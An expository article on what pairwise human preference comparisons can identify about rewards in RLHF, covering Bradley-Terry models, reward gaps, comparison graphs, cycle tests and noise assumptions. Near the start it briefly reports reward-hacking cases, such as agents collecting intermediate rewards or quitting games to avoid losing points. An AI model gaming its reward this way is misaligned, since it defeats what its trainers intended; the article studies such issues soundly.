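# What pairwise human preference data can and cannot identify about intended behaviour

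## Preference comparisons, random utility and identification

A preference comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers of language models collect these records in large numbers and use them to steer a model towards the behaviour people want, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or how much better the winner was. Training needs numbers, however, so developers derive them by combining the choices with assumptions about how people choose. Economists have long faced the same problem with data on shoppers and commuters. They ask what unlimited data of this kind would settle, and what would still depend on the assumptions.

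Trainers use comparisons because writing a numerical reward by hand often fails. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list systems that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Comparing is also easier than scoring. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can say which of two paragraphs is better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace the modern method to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011.

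### From a comparison to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset, which holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. When prompted for the name of the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred GPT-4's response. The training record consists of the prompt, the winner and the loser, so it would be the same whether the evaluator wanted the correct name or the careful tone.

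Some projects ask evaluators to rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. The labels are judgments whether they come from rankings or direct comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluators work under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

As more evaluators compare the same two responses, the share won by one of them approaches a fixed number, the choice probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat this probability as the basic information in comparison data, whatever process produced the choices. As a running example, suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and unlimited data show that A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5.

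The next step is to fit a reward, a number that represents how good a response is. In practice, the trainer replaces a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number for each prompt and response. The difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt is the reward gap. A formula converts each gap into a predicted probability that one response will be chosen over the other, and the trainer adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

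Suppose evaluators compare A and B 300 times and A wins 200. For a reward gap d in favour of A, the usual formula gives a total loss of

200 × log(1 + exp(−d)) + 100 × log(1 + exp(d)).

The loss is 207.9 at a gap of zero and 238.1 at a gap of 2. It is lowest, at 191.0, when d = log 2, or about 0.69, where the predicted probability that A wins is exactly 2/3. As Rawat notes, an economist would recognise this calculation as a binary logit. A real reward model also has to score responses, prompts and users that the data do not cover, so it works from features of the text instead of fitting each response separately. In the simplest version, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses.

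The trainer then uses the reward to change the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each response to a prompt. Raising the reward without any limit is risky, because a fitted reward is least reliable for responses unlike those that evaluators saw, and training can find responses that score well and read badly. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

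The reference model is the starting point for training, usually a model already trained on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability in the reference model by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Many systems approach this policy by generating responses, scoring them and updating the model in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model as the reward.

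Papers use different symbols for the penalty weight in this objective, which can confuse readers. Liu and colleagues write τ, and Rawat writes λ with a subscript. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for the inverse of the weight, so a larger β in their formulas moves the policy further from the reference model.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. Liu and colleagues describe AI-generated labels as a much cheaper substitute and say that automatic checkers provide the reward for mathematics and code. They still consider human feedback necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

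### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry model

The formula that turns a reward gap into a probability rests on a theory of why choices vary. In a random utility model, the chooser picks the response whose reward plus a random term is highest. ("Utility" is the economist's word for reward.) The random term stands for whatever moves a choice apart from the reward, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood. For two responses A and B, the evaluator picks A when

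r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B),

which is the same as saying that the difference in random terms, ε(B) − ε(A), is smaller than the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The choice probability is therefore a function of the gap alone:

P(A beats B) = F(r(A) − r(B)).

F is the link function. It increases with the gap. If the two random terms are independent and have the same distribution, F also equals one half at a gap of zero and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so the two responses' chances of winning sum to one. The distribution of the random terms fixes the exact shape of F. Normal random terms give the normal curve. The more common assumption in alignment research is that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape that statisticians also use for the largest of many draws. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms of equal spread has a logistic distribution, and *The Representation-Rationalizability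 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) obtains the standard formula this way. The result is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equivalently, the log-odds that one option beats another equal the gap between their rewards. In the running example, let the exponentiated rewards of A, B and C be 4, 2 and 1, which makes the rewards 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Then A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. The corresponding odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds of A beating C are the product of the other two. This restricts the behaviour the model can fit. If A beat C only 70% of the time and the other two probabilities stayed the same, no three rewards could match all three.

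The formula also fixes the unit of reward by setting sharpness to one. Sharpness is how strongly choices respond to a given reward gap, and it depends on the spread of the random terms.

A Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences traces these ideas through psychology, statistics and economics. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled comparisons between stimuli as comparisons between impressions with normally distributed noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of the same form from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Daniel McFadden then brought the approach into econometrics. According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), his 1974 work formalised random utility models and introduced the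 multinomial logit, which extends the logistic formula to choices among many options.

In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden describes his early test of the method, in which a research team surveyed travellers in the San Francisco Bay Area before the BART rail system opened. The team predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. Likewise, a reward model can predict choices well even if parts of its account of people's behaviour are wrong.

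### Identification, observational equivalence and the identified set

In econometrics, identification concerns what an unlimited sample could show, rather than what a finite one does. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, describes it roughly as asking whether knowing the population behind the data would determine the quantity of interest and, if not, what the analyst could still learn. This question comes before the choice of estimator, because no estimator can converge to the true value of a quantity that the population doesn't determine.

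For comparison data, knowing the population means knowing the choice probability for every pair that evaluators see, not for every pair that could exist. Lewbel gives the example of an experimenter who picks the temperature for each run. Unlimited runs reveal the outcome only at temperatures the experimenter can reach. Similarly, unlimited comparisons among A, B and C give no direct evidence about a fourth response that was never compared with them. The sampling distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the trainer picks pairs to show, sets this limit.

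Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Rawat gives a numerical example in which the two "responses" are keeping and replacing an engine with low mileage. The true rewards are 1 and −0.5. Inferring the rewards from the trained policy, as DPO does, gives 0.239 and −1.261. The gap is 1.5 in each pair, so the two pairs predict the same choice probabilities, and nobody could tell from comparisons which pair is true.

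A quantity is identified if it takes the same value under every explanation that fits unlimited data and the stated assumptions. In Rawat's case, the Bradley–Terry model identifies the gap between the two levels but not the levels themselves. The identified set contains every value that fits, so a quantity is identified when this set has only one value.

Identified sets depend on assumptions as well as data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a method for separating their effects. The analyst first finds the set that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how each changes the set. For example, suppose evaluators have compared A with B and B with C, with the results above, but not A with C, and the analyst wants to know the probability that A beats C.

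- The data alone allow anything from 0 to 1.
- Now assume that one reward and some increasing link function lie behind all the choices. A has a higher reward than B, and B a higher one than C, so the gap between A and C exceeds the gap between A and B. A must then beat C with a probability above 2/3. Every value between 2/3 and 1 remains possible.
- Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, and the answer is 4/5.

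The Bradley–Terry model shrank the set from the whole range to a single number without any further comparisons. This convenience is a reason for caution, and Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl that analysts should resist the temptation to choose a model because it identifies the quantity they want.

Sampling error is a separate problem. With 100 comparisons of A and B, the share that A wins will typically differ from 2/3 by about 0.05, and the estimated reward gap will differ from 0.69 by about 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons, these errors fall to about 0.005 and 0.02. More comparisons of A with B and B with C do not narrow the interval from 2/3 to 1 in the second step above; they only make its estimated endpoint more exact. A standard error for a fitted reward gap measures sampling error and takes the link function as given, so it can be very small even when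 the gap is badly wrong.

### What "intended behaviour" can mean

Some gaps in what preference data reveal about a reward are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a gap matters. A data source is sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in that use. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes neither the choices nor the trained policy, so it does not matter that comparisons cannot reveal the reward's overall level.

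To apply the test, the trainer has to say what result is intended. "Intended behaviour" can refer to at least five targets. The first four rows below assume that a single reward and an increasing link function generate the choices.

| Target | In the running example | What the trainer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The best response | A | Which response wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others |
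| The order of responses | A, B, C | Which response wins more than half of the comparisons, for each pair |
| The reward gaps | 0.69 between A and B, 0.69 between B and C | The choice probabilities themselves, and the link function |
| The penalised policy | 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, if the reference model gives equal probabilities and β = 1 | The reward gaps, the reference model and β |
| The average reward over people | 1.39, 0.69 and 0, if all evaluators share these rewards | Each person's reward gaps in a common unit, and a weight for each person |

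Identifying the best response requires the least information from the data. The trainer could find that A is best without comparing B with C or assuming a shape for the link function.

The order of the rewards is enough to rank individual responses, but comparing policies that spread probability over several responses can also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose one policy always gives B and another gives A half the time and C half the time. With the rewards of the running example, both have an average reward of 0.69. If the rewards of A, B and C were 3, 1 and 0, their order would be the same, but the mixed policy would be better, averaging 1.5 against 1. If they were 3, 2 and 0, again in the same order, it would be worse, averaging 1.5 against 2.

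Inconsistency in evaluators' choices provides information about the size of the gap in reward between two responses. If every evaluator always picked the response with the higher reward, A would beat B every time, whether the gap was tiny or huge. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the rewards, while comparisons with logistic noise also reveal the sizes of the gaps. They caution that the second result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds.

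Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward, which discards the choice proportions. In the running example, a majority vote turns 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 into three certain wins. Even unlimited data would then identify only the preference order, and an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would push all three reward gaps towards infinity.

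The penalised policy does not depend on the level of the reward, so finding it does not require the full reward. It does depend on the reference model and β, which the trainer chooses and the comparisons cannot supply. Rawat can therefore call the reward from RLHF only partially identified and still hold that the method produces useful policies.

The average reward over people is the hardest of these targets to identify. Pooled data do not record who made which comparison, so a choice probability of 2/3 could mean that every evaluator chooses A over B two thirds of the time, or that two thirds of evaluators firmly prefer A. The average reward can differ between the two cases. Liu and colleagues argue that when evaluators differ, the main difficulty is deciding which target to estimate: an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or some compromise among them. Researchers still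 have to make this choice when they fit a more flexible model.

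## Recovering reward differences when the choice model is known

Suppose evaluators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with sharpness set to one. Unlimited comparisons of two responses then give the exact gap between their rewards. To see why, divide the probability that A wins by the probability that B wins. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)) = exp(r(A) − r(B)).

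Taking the logarithm of both sides shows that the log-odds that A wins equal the reward gap. In the running example, the 2-to-1 odds of A beating B give a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Any other gap would predict a different probability, so the comparisons identify the gap.

### The constant for each prompt

Evaluators normally compare responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons identify only the differences between those responses' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every reward on another would not change any predicted choice. More generally, if r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) are observationally equivalent for any function C of the prompt alone.

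*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this ambiguity does not change the penalised policy. Adding C(x) to the rewards multiplies every response's weight in the policy formula by the same factor exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, adding 5 to each reward in the running example changes the weights from 4, 2 and 1 to about 594, 297 and 148, but the policy's probabilities are still 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

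The constant can still affect training before it reaches that policy. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compares its own method and DPO with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns to estimate the expected reward on each prompt. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same policy updates under the first two methods but not under PPO. Rafailov and colleagues mention the common precaution of shifting the rewards so that they average zero on each prompt.

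A second problem arises when trainers combine several reward models to guard against any one model's errors. Suppose one model scores A at 2 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. Taking the lower score for each response gives a tie at 0. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores are now 2 and 0, so A wins. Subtracting 10 instead gives −10 and −9, so B wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians across models are meaningless for this reason. They add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the sum towards zero.

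### Trade-offs between prompts

If a policy could set its probabilities on each prompt separately, it could be optimal on every prompt at once. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that improves its answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. The trainer then has to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others.

The constants play no part in this calculation. For a given prompt, the difference in average reward between policies π₁ and π₂ is the sum over responses of

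[π₁(y) − π₂(y)] × r(x, y).

Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so any constant added to r(x, y) drops out. The reward differences remain, and their sizes matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three prompts, one of them a critical medical question. One model is better on the medical question by 100 units of reward, and the other is better on each of the remaining prompts by 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first has the higher total reward.

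The paper proves that no algorithm that learns only which response is better can always select the best available model. It also reports a DPO run in which 27% of 100 tracked validation prompts had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen. That result shows that training lowers the loss on some prompts while raising it on others, but not whether these tradeoffs are the right ones. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies a similar problem and lets the algorithm request unlimited comparisons of any pairs, with perfectly accurate labels.

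Both papers assume that the data give only the order of the responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probabilities also give the size of the reward gap between them. A gap of 0.2 means that the better response wins 55% of the time, and a gap of 3 means that it wins 95% of the time, so unlimited data can settle which prompt matters more. In practice, no real dataset could distinguish a gap of 100, at which the worse response would win about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, from a gap of 30. The calculation also assumes that evaluators are equally reliable on every prompt. If medical answers are harder to judge and choices about them are noisier, the estimated gaps on medical prompts will be too small relative to the others.

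### The comparison graph

Evaluators do not have to compare every pair, because reward gaps can be added. In the running example, comparing A with B and B with C also gives the gap between A and C, which is 0.69 + 0.69 ≈ 1.39.

The comparison graph joins two responses whenever evaluators have compared them. Adding the log-odds along a path in this graph gives the reward gap between the responses at its ends, so the data identify every gap when paths connect all the responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state the standard condition that, on a connected graph, fixing one reward or the sum of all the rewards determines every reward.

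With n responses, the smallest connected graph has n − 1 pairs, but not every set of n − 1 pairs connects all the responses. For four responses, the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D determine every reward difference. The pairs A–B, B–C and A–C leave out D, and the third pair is redundant because the first two already determine the difference between A and C.

That redundancy is useful for testing the model. Ten responses form 45 possible pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model has to match all 45 probabilities with only nine independent reward differences. Nine connected pairs are enough to determine those differences, so the other 36 can show that the model is wrong. If the data cover only n − 1 connected pairs, the model can fit any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

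### Testing the model around cycles

A cycle is a path of comparisons that returns to its starting point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps around a cycle cancel, so the log-odds must sum to zero. In the running example, the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives

log 2 + log 2 + log(1/4) = 0.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the condition to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good and give an equivalent version in probabilities. If each pair is compared once afresh, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three results go the other way. Here the chances are 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which both equal 4/45.

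Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of a connected graph, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly. We can construct the rewards by setting the reward of one reference response to zero and giving every other response the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to the reference response. The cycle condition ensures that all paths give the same sum.

If one probability in the running example changes, so that A beats C 70% of the time, the log-odds of A against C fall from 1.39 to 0.85. The log-odds around the cycle then sum to 0.54 instead of zero, so the model fails the test. A training run would still return three rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that evaluators saw more often.

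A failed test does not show what is wrong with the model. If A beats C 70% of the time, a single reward could still explain the choices with a link function that flattens out faster than the logistic curve. At 60%, no single reward can explain them with a link function common to all pairs, because A would have to beat C at least as often as it beats B, which is 2/3 of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. At 40%, the majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three responses agrees with all of them.

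With finite data, the sum around a cycle will rarely be exactly zero, even when the model is correct. If evaluators compare each pair 100 times, the standard error of the sum in the altered example is about 0.37, so a discrepancy of 0.54 could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.12, and the same discrepancy would be clear evidence against the model.

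*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a formal test that uses the whole graph to check whether the data fit the model. When evaluators compare every pair of n responses k times, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect, measured by the paper's index of average distance from the model, is proportional to 1/√(nk). With many responses, a test can therefore detect a departure even if evaluators compare each pair only a few times, provided the graph is well connected.

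*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether choices made by language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. It found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset, which rules out a single reward with independent, identically distributed random terms. This does not show that human evaluators behave the same way, but it matters for projects that replace human labels with AI-generated ones, because changing the link function would not repair the fit.

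### Split graphs and responses that always win

Suppose evaluators compare A with B and C with D, all responses to one prompt, but never compare A or B with C or D. The comparison graph then has two disconnected parts. If A beats B with probability 2/3, and C beats D with the same probability, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of 0.69 within each pair. The data don't identify the reward gap between the two pairs.

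The unknown constant now affects the policy, because the probabilities of all four responses to the prompt must sum to 1. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, A has a probability of 1/3 if the two parts are level. If the exponentiated rewards of C and D are ten times as large, A's probability is 6%. If they are a tenth as large, it is 61%. More comparisons of A with B would not narrow this range, but comparing B with C would determine the constant.

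In real preference datasets, the comparison graph has many such splits. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts these datasets with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons and the graph consists of isolated pairs. Estimating N separate rewards from random pairs would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

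Reward models get around this problem by calculating the reward from features of the text, so a comparison of two responses also provides evidence about others with similar features. The trainer's choice of features and network thus supplies connections that the comparisons lack. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that learned rewards can still be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

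Suppose the reward is a weight for accuracy plus a weight for caution, and every comparison sets an accurate, cautious answer against an inaccurate, incautious one. If the first kind wins 90% of the time, the two weights must add up to log 9, or 2.20, but the data don't determine how that total is split between them. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that change the reward gaps. To separate the two weights, the trainer needs some pairs that differ in accuracy alone or in caution alone.

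Sun and colleagues also argue for asking evaluators to compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons connect the graphs of two prompts and identify the difference between their constants. The penalised policy does not depend on those constants, so the reason to collect these comparisons is to estimate a shared reward function more efficiently.

A connected graph can still fail to give finite rewards if one response always wins. No finite reward gap produces a win probability of one, so the winner's fitted reward rises without limit. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by L. R. Ford showing that a finite, unique fit exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other.

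Small samples can violate this condition by chance. If A beats C with probability 4/5, it will win all of ten comparisons about 11% of the time. Where each pair appears only once, the winner has won every comparison of that pair, so an unrestricted fit would make every gap infinite. Trainers can keep the estimates finite with a penalty on large rewards or a prior distribution, but that choice then determines the size of the estimated gaps. For ten wins out of ten, adding 0.1 times the squared gap to the loss gives a gap of 2.8, and adding 0.01 times gives 4.7.

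### When a dataset fits the model

The cycle condition starts from choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues start from the records themselves and ask what a dataset must look like for the Bradley–Terry model to represent it. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of records in which the prompt is x, the winner is y and the loser is y′. The model can represent the data if and only if there is a positive function h such that

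P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that evaluators compared. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and h is the exponentiated reward. In the running example, h equals 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. If A beats C 70% of the time, no such function exists.

They then describe a way of producing data that always satisfies this condition. For each prompt, draw the winner from one distribution, p₊, and independently draw the loser from another, p₋. The Bradley–Terry model represents the result exactly, with the reward

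r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)].

Suppose winners are A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and losers are each of the three with probability 1/3. The record "A beat B" then has probability 4/21, and "B beat A" has probability 2/21. The odds are 2 to 1, as in the running example, and the other two pairs also match it. (Some draws produce the same response twice, and those records carry no information.)

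The theorem's converse is weaker. If the Bradley–Terry model represents a dataset, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities, but winners and losers in the original dataset need not be independent. For instance, when evaluators see the three pairs of the running example equally often, the model fits perfectly even though the winner and loser cannot be independent, because they are always different responses.

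This limits the use of independence as a diagnostic. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for it and warn that the model may be wrong when, for example, a project creates each winner by editing the loser. Dependence is a reason to look more closely, but only a failure of the ratio condition proves that the model does not fit. Edited pairs fail that condition if the edited version always wins, because the odds are then infinite.

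The theorem also shows that the Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons well even when they don't reflect anyone's preferences. A project could draw its winners from a strong language model and its losers from a weak one, without asking any evaluator to choose. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these records exactly, and the fitted reward would measure how much more often the strong model gives a response than the weak one does.

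Pukdee and colleagues also study how quickly a fitted reward learns to order responses correctly. Their bounds depend on two quantities, the margin and connectivity. The margin is the size of the true reward gap, and it matters because a small error is less likely to reverse a large gap. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons can distinguish between candidate rewards that differ on the responses used for evaluation. It is zero when two candidates have the same gaps on every training pair but different gaps in the evaluation, so the comparisons cannot identify the evaluation gaps. When connectivity is positive but small, the gaps are identified, but estimating them takes many comparisons.

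In the three-response example, suppose a trainer divides a fixed number of comparisons equally among the chosen pairs and treats each reward as a separate unknown. Connectivity is then half as large with only A–B and B–C as with all three pairs, and it is zero with A–B alone.

To see whether the two quantities matter on real data, the researchers trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on prompts from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, using labels from a stronger reward model.

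| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margin, and UltraFeedback combined a large margin with fairly high connectivity. This pattern agrees with the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

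### Comparisons of multi-step behaviour

So far each response has had a single reward. But an agent that searches, runs code and then answers takes several steps, and a trainer may want a reward for each. The evaluator compares whole sequences of steps, called trajectories, by their total reward, which may give later steps less weight. Skalse and colleagues work out which assignments of rewards to steps would remain possible even after unlimited comparisons.

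Two functions can express whether data suffice for a task. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward R would generate, and let g(R) be the result the trainer wants, such as the best policy. The data suffice if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The table shows what five kinds of comparison data leave undetermined. "Logistic" means choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known sharpness. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, while a complete trajectory begins at one of the agent's starting points.

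| What evaluators compare | Noise | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Logistic | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Complete trajectories | Logistic | How total reward divides between steps, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Fragments of any length | None | The unit of reward and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
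| Complete trajectories | None | The division between steps, the unit and the rewards of unreachable steps, and possibly more |
| Gambles over complete trajectories | None | The division between steps, the unit and the rewards of unreachable steps |

The result in the first row is surprisingly strong because it leaves no unknown constant. Fragments can be of any length, including an empty one whose total reward is zero. If an evaluator prefers a particular step to this empty fragment with probability 2/3, the reward of that step is log 2. Such a comparison is hard to imagine for language model responses, so the second row is closer to practice.

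Complete trajectories leave the division between steps open because the trainer can move reward from one step to another without changing any total. Suppose a step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and an agent searches and then answers. Adding 1.8 to the reward for searching and subtracting 2 from the reward for answering leaves the total the same, since 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Researchers call the general form of this change potential shaping. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds

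γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount, 0.9 in this case. Along a trajectory all the added terms cancel except the first, −Φ(start). If Φ is the same at every starting point, all totals shift equally and no comparison changes. The shift does not alter which policy is best, so this ambiguity is harmless for finding one.

When evaluators choose without noise, their comparisons of gambles provide some information about the sizes of reward gaps that their other comparisons do not. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the reward of B is halfway between the rewards of A and C. Such choices determine the relative sizes of the gaps but not their unit, since doubling every reward would leave all the choices the same.

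A trainer can find the policy with the highest average reward without knowing the missing unit, but the penalised policy depends on it. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, doubling the rewards in the running example changes the weights from 4, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 1, which raises the probability of A from 57% to 76%. Comparisons with logistic noise of known sharpness supply the unit and so are enough to determine the penalised policy, but comparisons of gambles are not.

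Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one environment and used in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and the trainer learns only that its average reward is zero. The two outcomes could be worth 1 and −1, or −1 and 1. If outcome 1 becomes 90% likely in the new environment, the average reward is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. They prove that any data source that determines only such averages, including expert demonstrations, can leave an action's reward completely undetermined once its outcome probabilities change. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this problem because evaluators judge each outcome separately. These comparisons still don't determine the reward of any step that could not occur in the first environment but can in the second.

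## Recovering rewards when the noise distribution is unknown

The exact reward gaps in the previous section depend on the assumption that evaluators have a logistic link and a sharpness of one. A trainer can partly test the shape of the link, and doesn't need to assume it if the comparisons are varied enough. But comparisons alone cannot separate sharpness from the size of the rewards.

### Sharpness and the unit of reward

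If evaluators have sharpness s, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = s × [r(A) − r(B)].

Comparisons determine only the product of the gap and the sharpness. In the running example, log-odds of 0.69 could come from a gap of 0.69 and a sharpness of 1, or from a gap of 0.23 and a sharpness of 3, and comparisons cannot distinguish the two.

By convention, econometricians fix the spread of the random terms and measure rewards in units of that spread. A logit model usually gives each Gumbel term a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, which sets sharpness to one. A probit model, which uses the normal link, usually gives the difference between the two random terms a variance of one. Either convention is harmless if the same unit applies everywhere.

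The convention causes errors when sharpness varies between prompts. Take two prompts with two responses each, where the better response wins 2/3 of the time on both. If evaluators are three times as sharp on the first prompt, its true reward gap is a third as large: 0.23, against 0.69 on the second. A standard fit gives 0.69 for both. A trainer who could improve the responses to only one prompt would then think the choice didn't matter, although improving the second is worth three times as much. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the fitted policy gives the better response on the first prompt a probability of 67%, while the true gap would give 56%.

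The fit can even reverse the prompts' order of importance. If the better response on the first prompt won 75% of the time, its fitted gap would be 1.10 but its true gap would be 0.37, below the 0.69 on the second prompt. In this way, the fit could understate the importance of medical questions, which evaluators may struggle to judge, relative to easily checked facts.

Researchers who study consumer choice have the same difficulty when they compare groups of respondents. Davis, Burton and Kragt explain in a working paper on choice models that if two groups have the same preferences and differ only in the variance of their errors, a logit model with unequal error variances can estimate the difference. In the running example, a group three times as sharp would have log-odds three times as large, so it would choose A over B 89% of the time instead of 67%, and A over C 98.5% of the time instead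 of 80%. A constant ratio between the groups' log-odds supports the idea that only sharpness differs, but the second group could also be equally noisy and care three times as much about everything.

Davis and colleagues also cite Hess and Rose's warning that a model may fail to separate differences in scale from differences in preferences even when it allows for both. Two prompts are harder to compare than two groups because the prompts have no responses in common. To look for a constant ratio, a trainer has to assume that some features, such as accuracy, have the same value on both prompts.

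### Logistic and normal noise compared

Suppose sharpness is the same everywhere and only the shape of the noise changes. Under the normal link, a response that beats its rival 2/3 of the time has a reward 0.431 higher. In the running example, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are therefore both 0.431, and the gap between A and C is 0.861. A then beats C with probability 0.8055 under the normal link, compared with 0.8 under the logistic link.

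The gap of 0.431 is smaller than the logistic gap of 0.693 only because the two models use different units. In both, the gap between A and C is twice each of the other gaps. Data could distinguish the models only by the half-percentage-point difference in their probabilities for the comparison between A and C.

Detecting the difference between the two predictions takes a lot of data. Even if the trainer knew the other two probabilities exactly, 20,000 comparisons of A and C would give a standard error of 0.0028, so the predictions would be just under two standard errors apart. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 41,000 comparisons.

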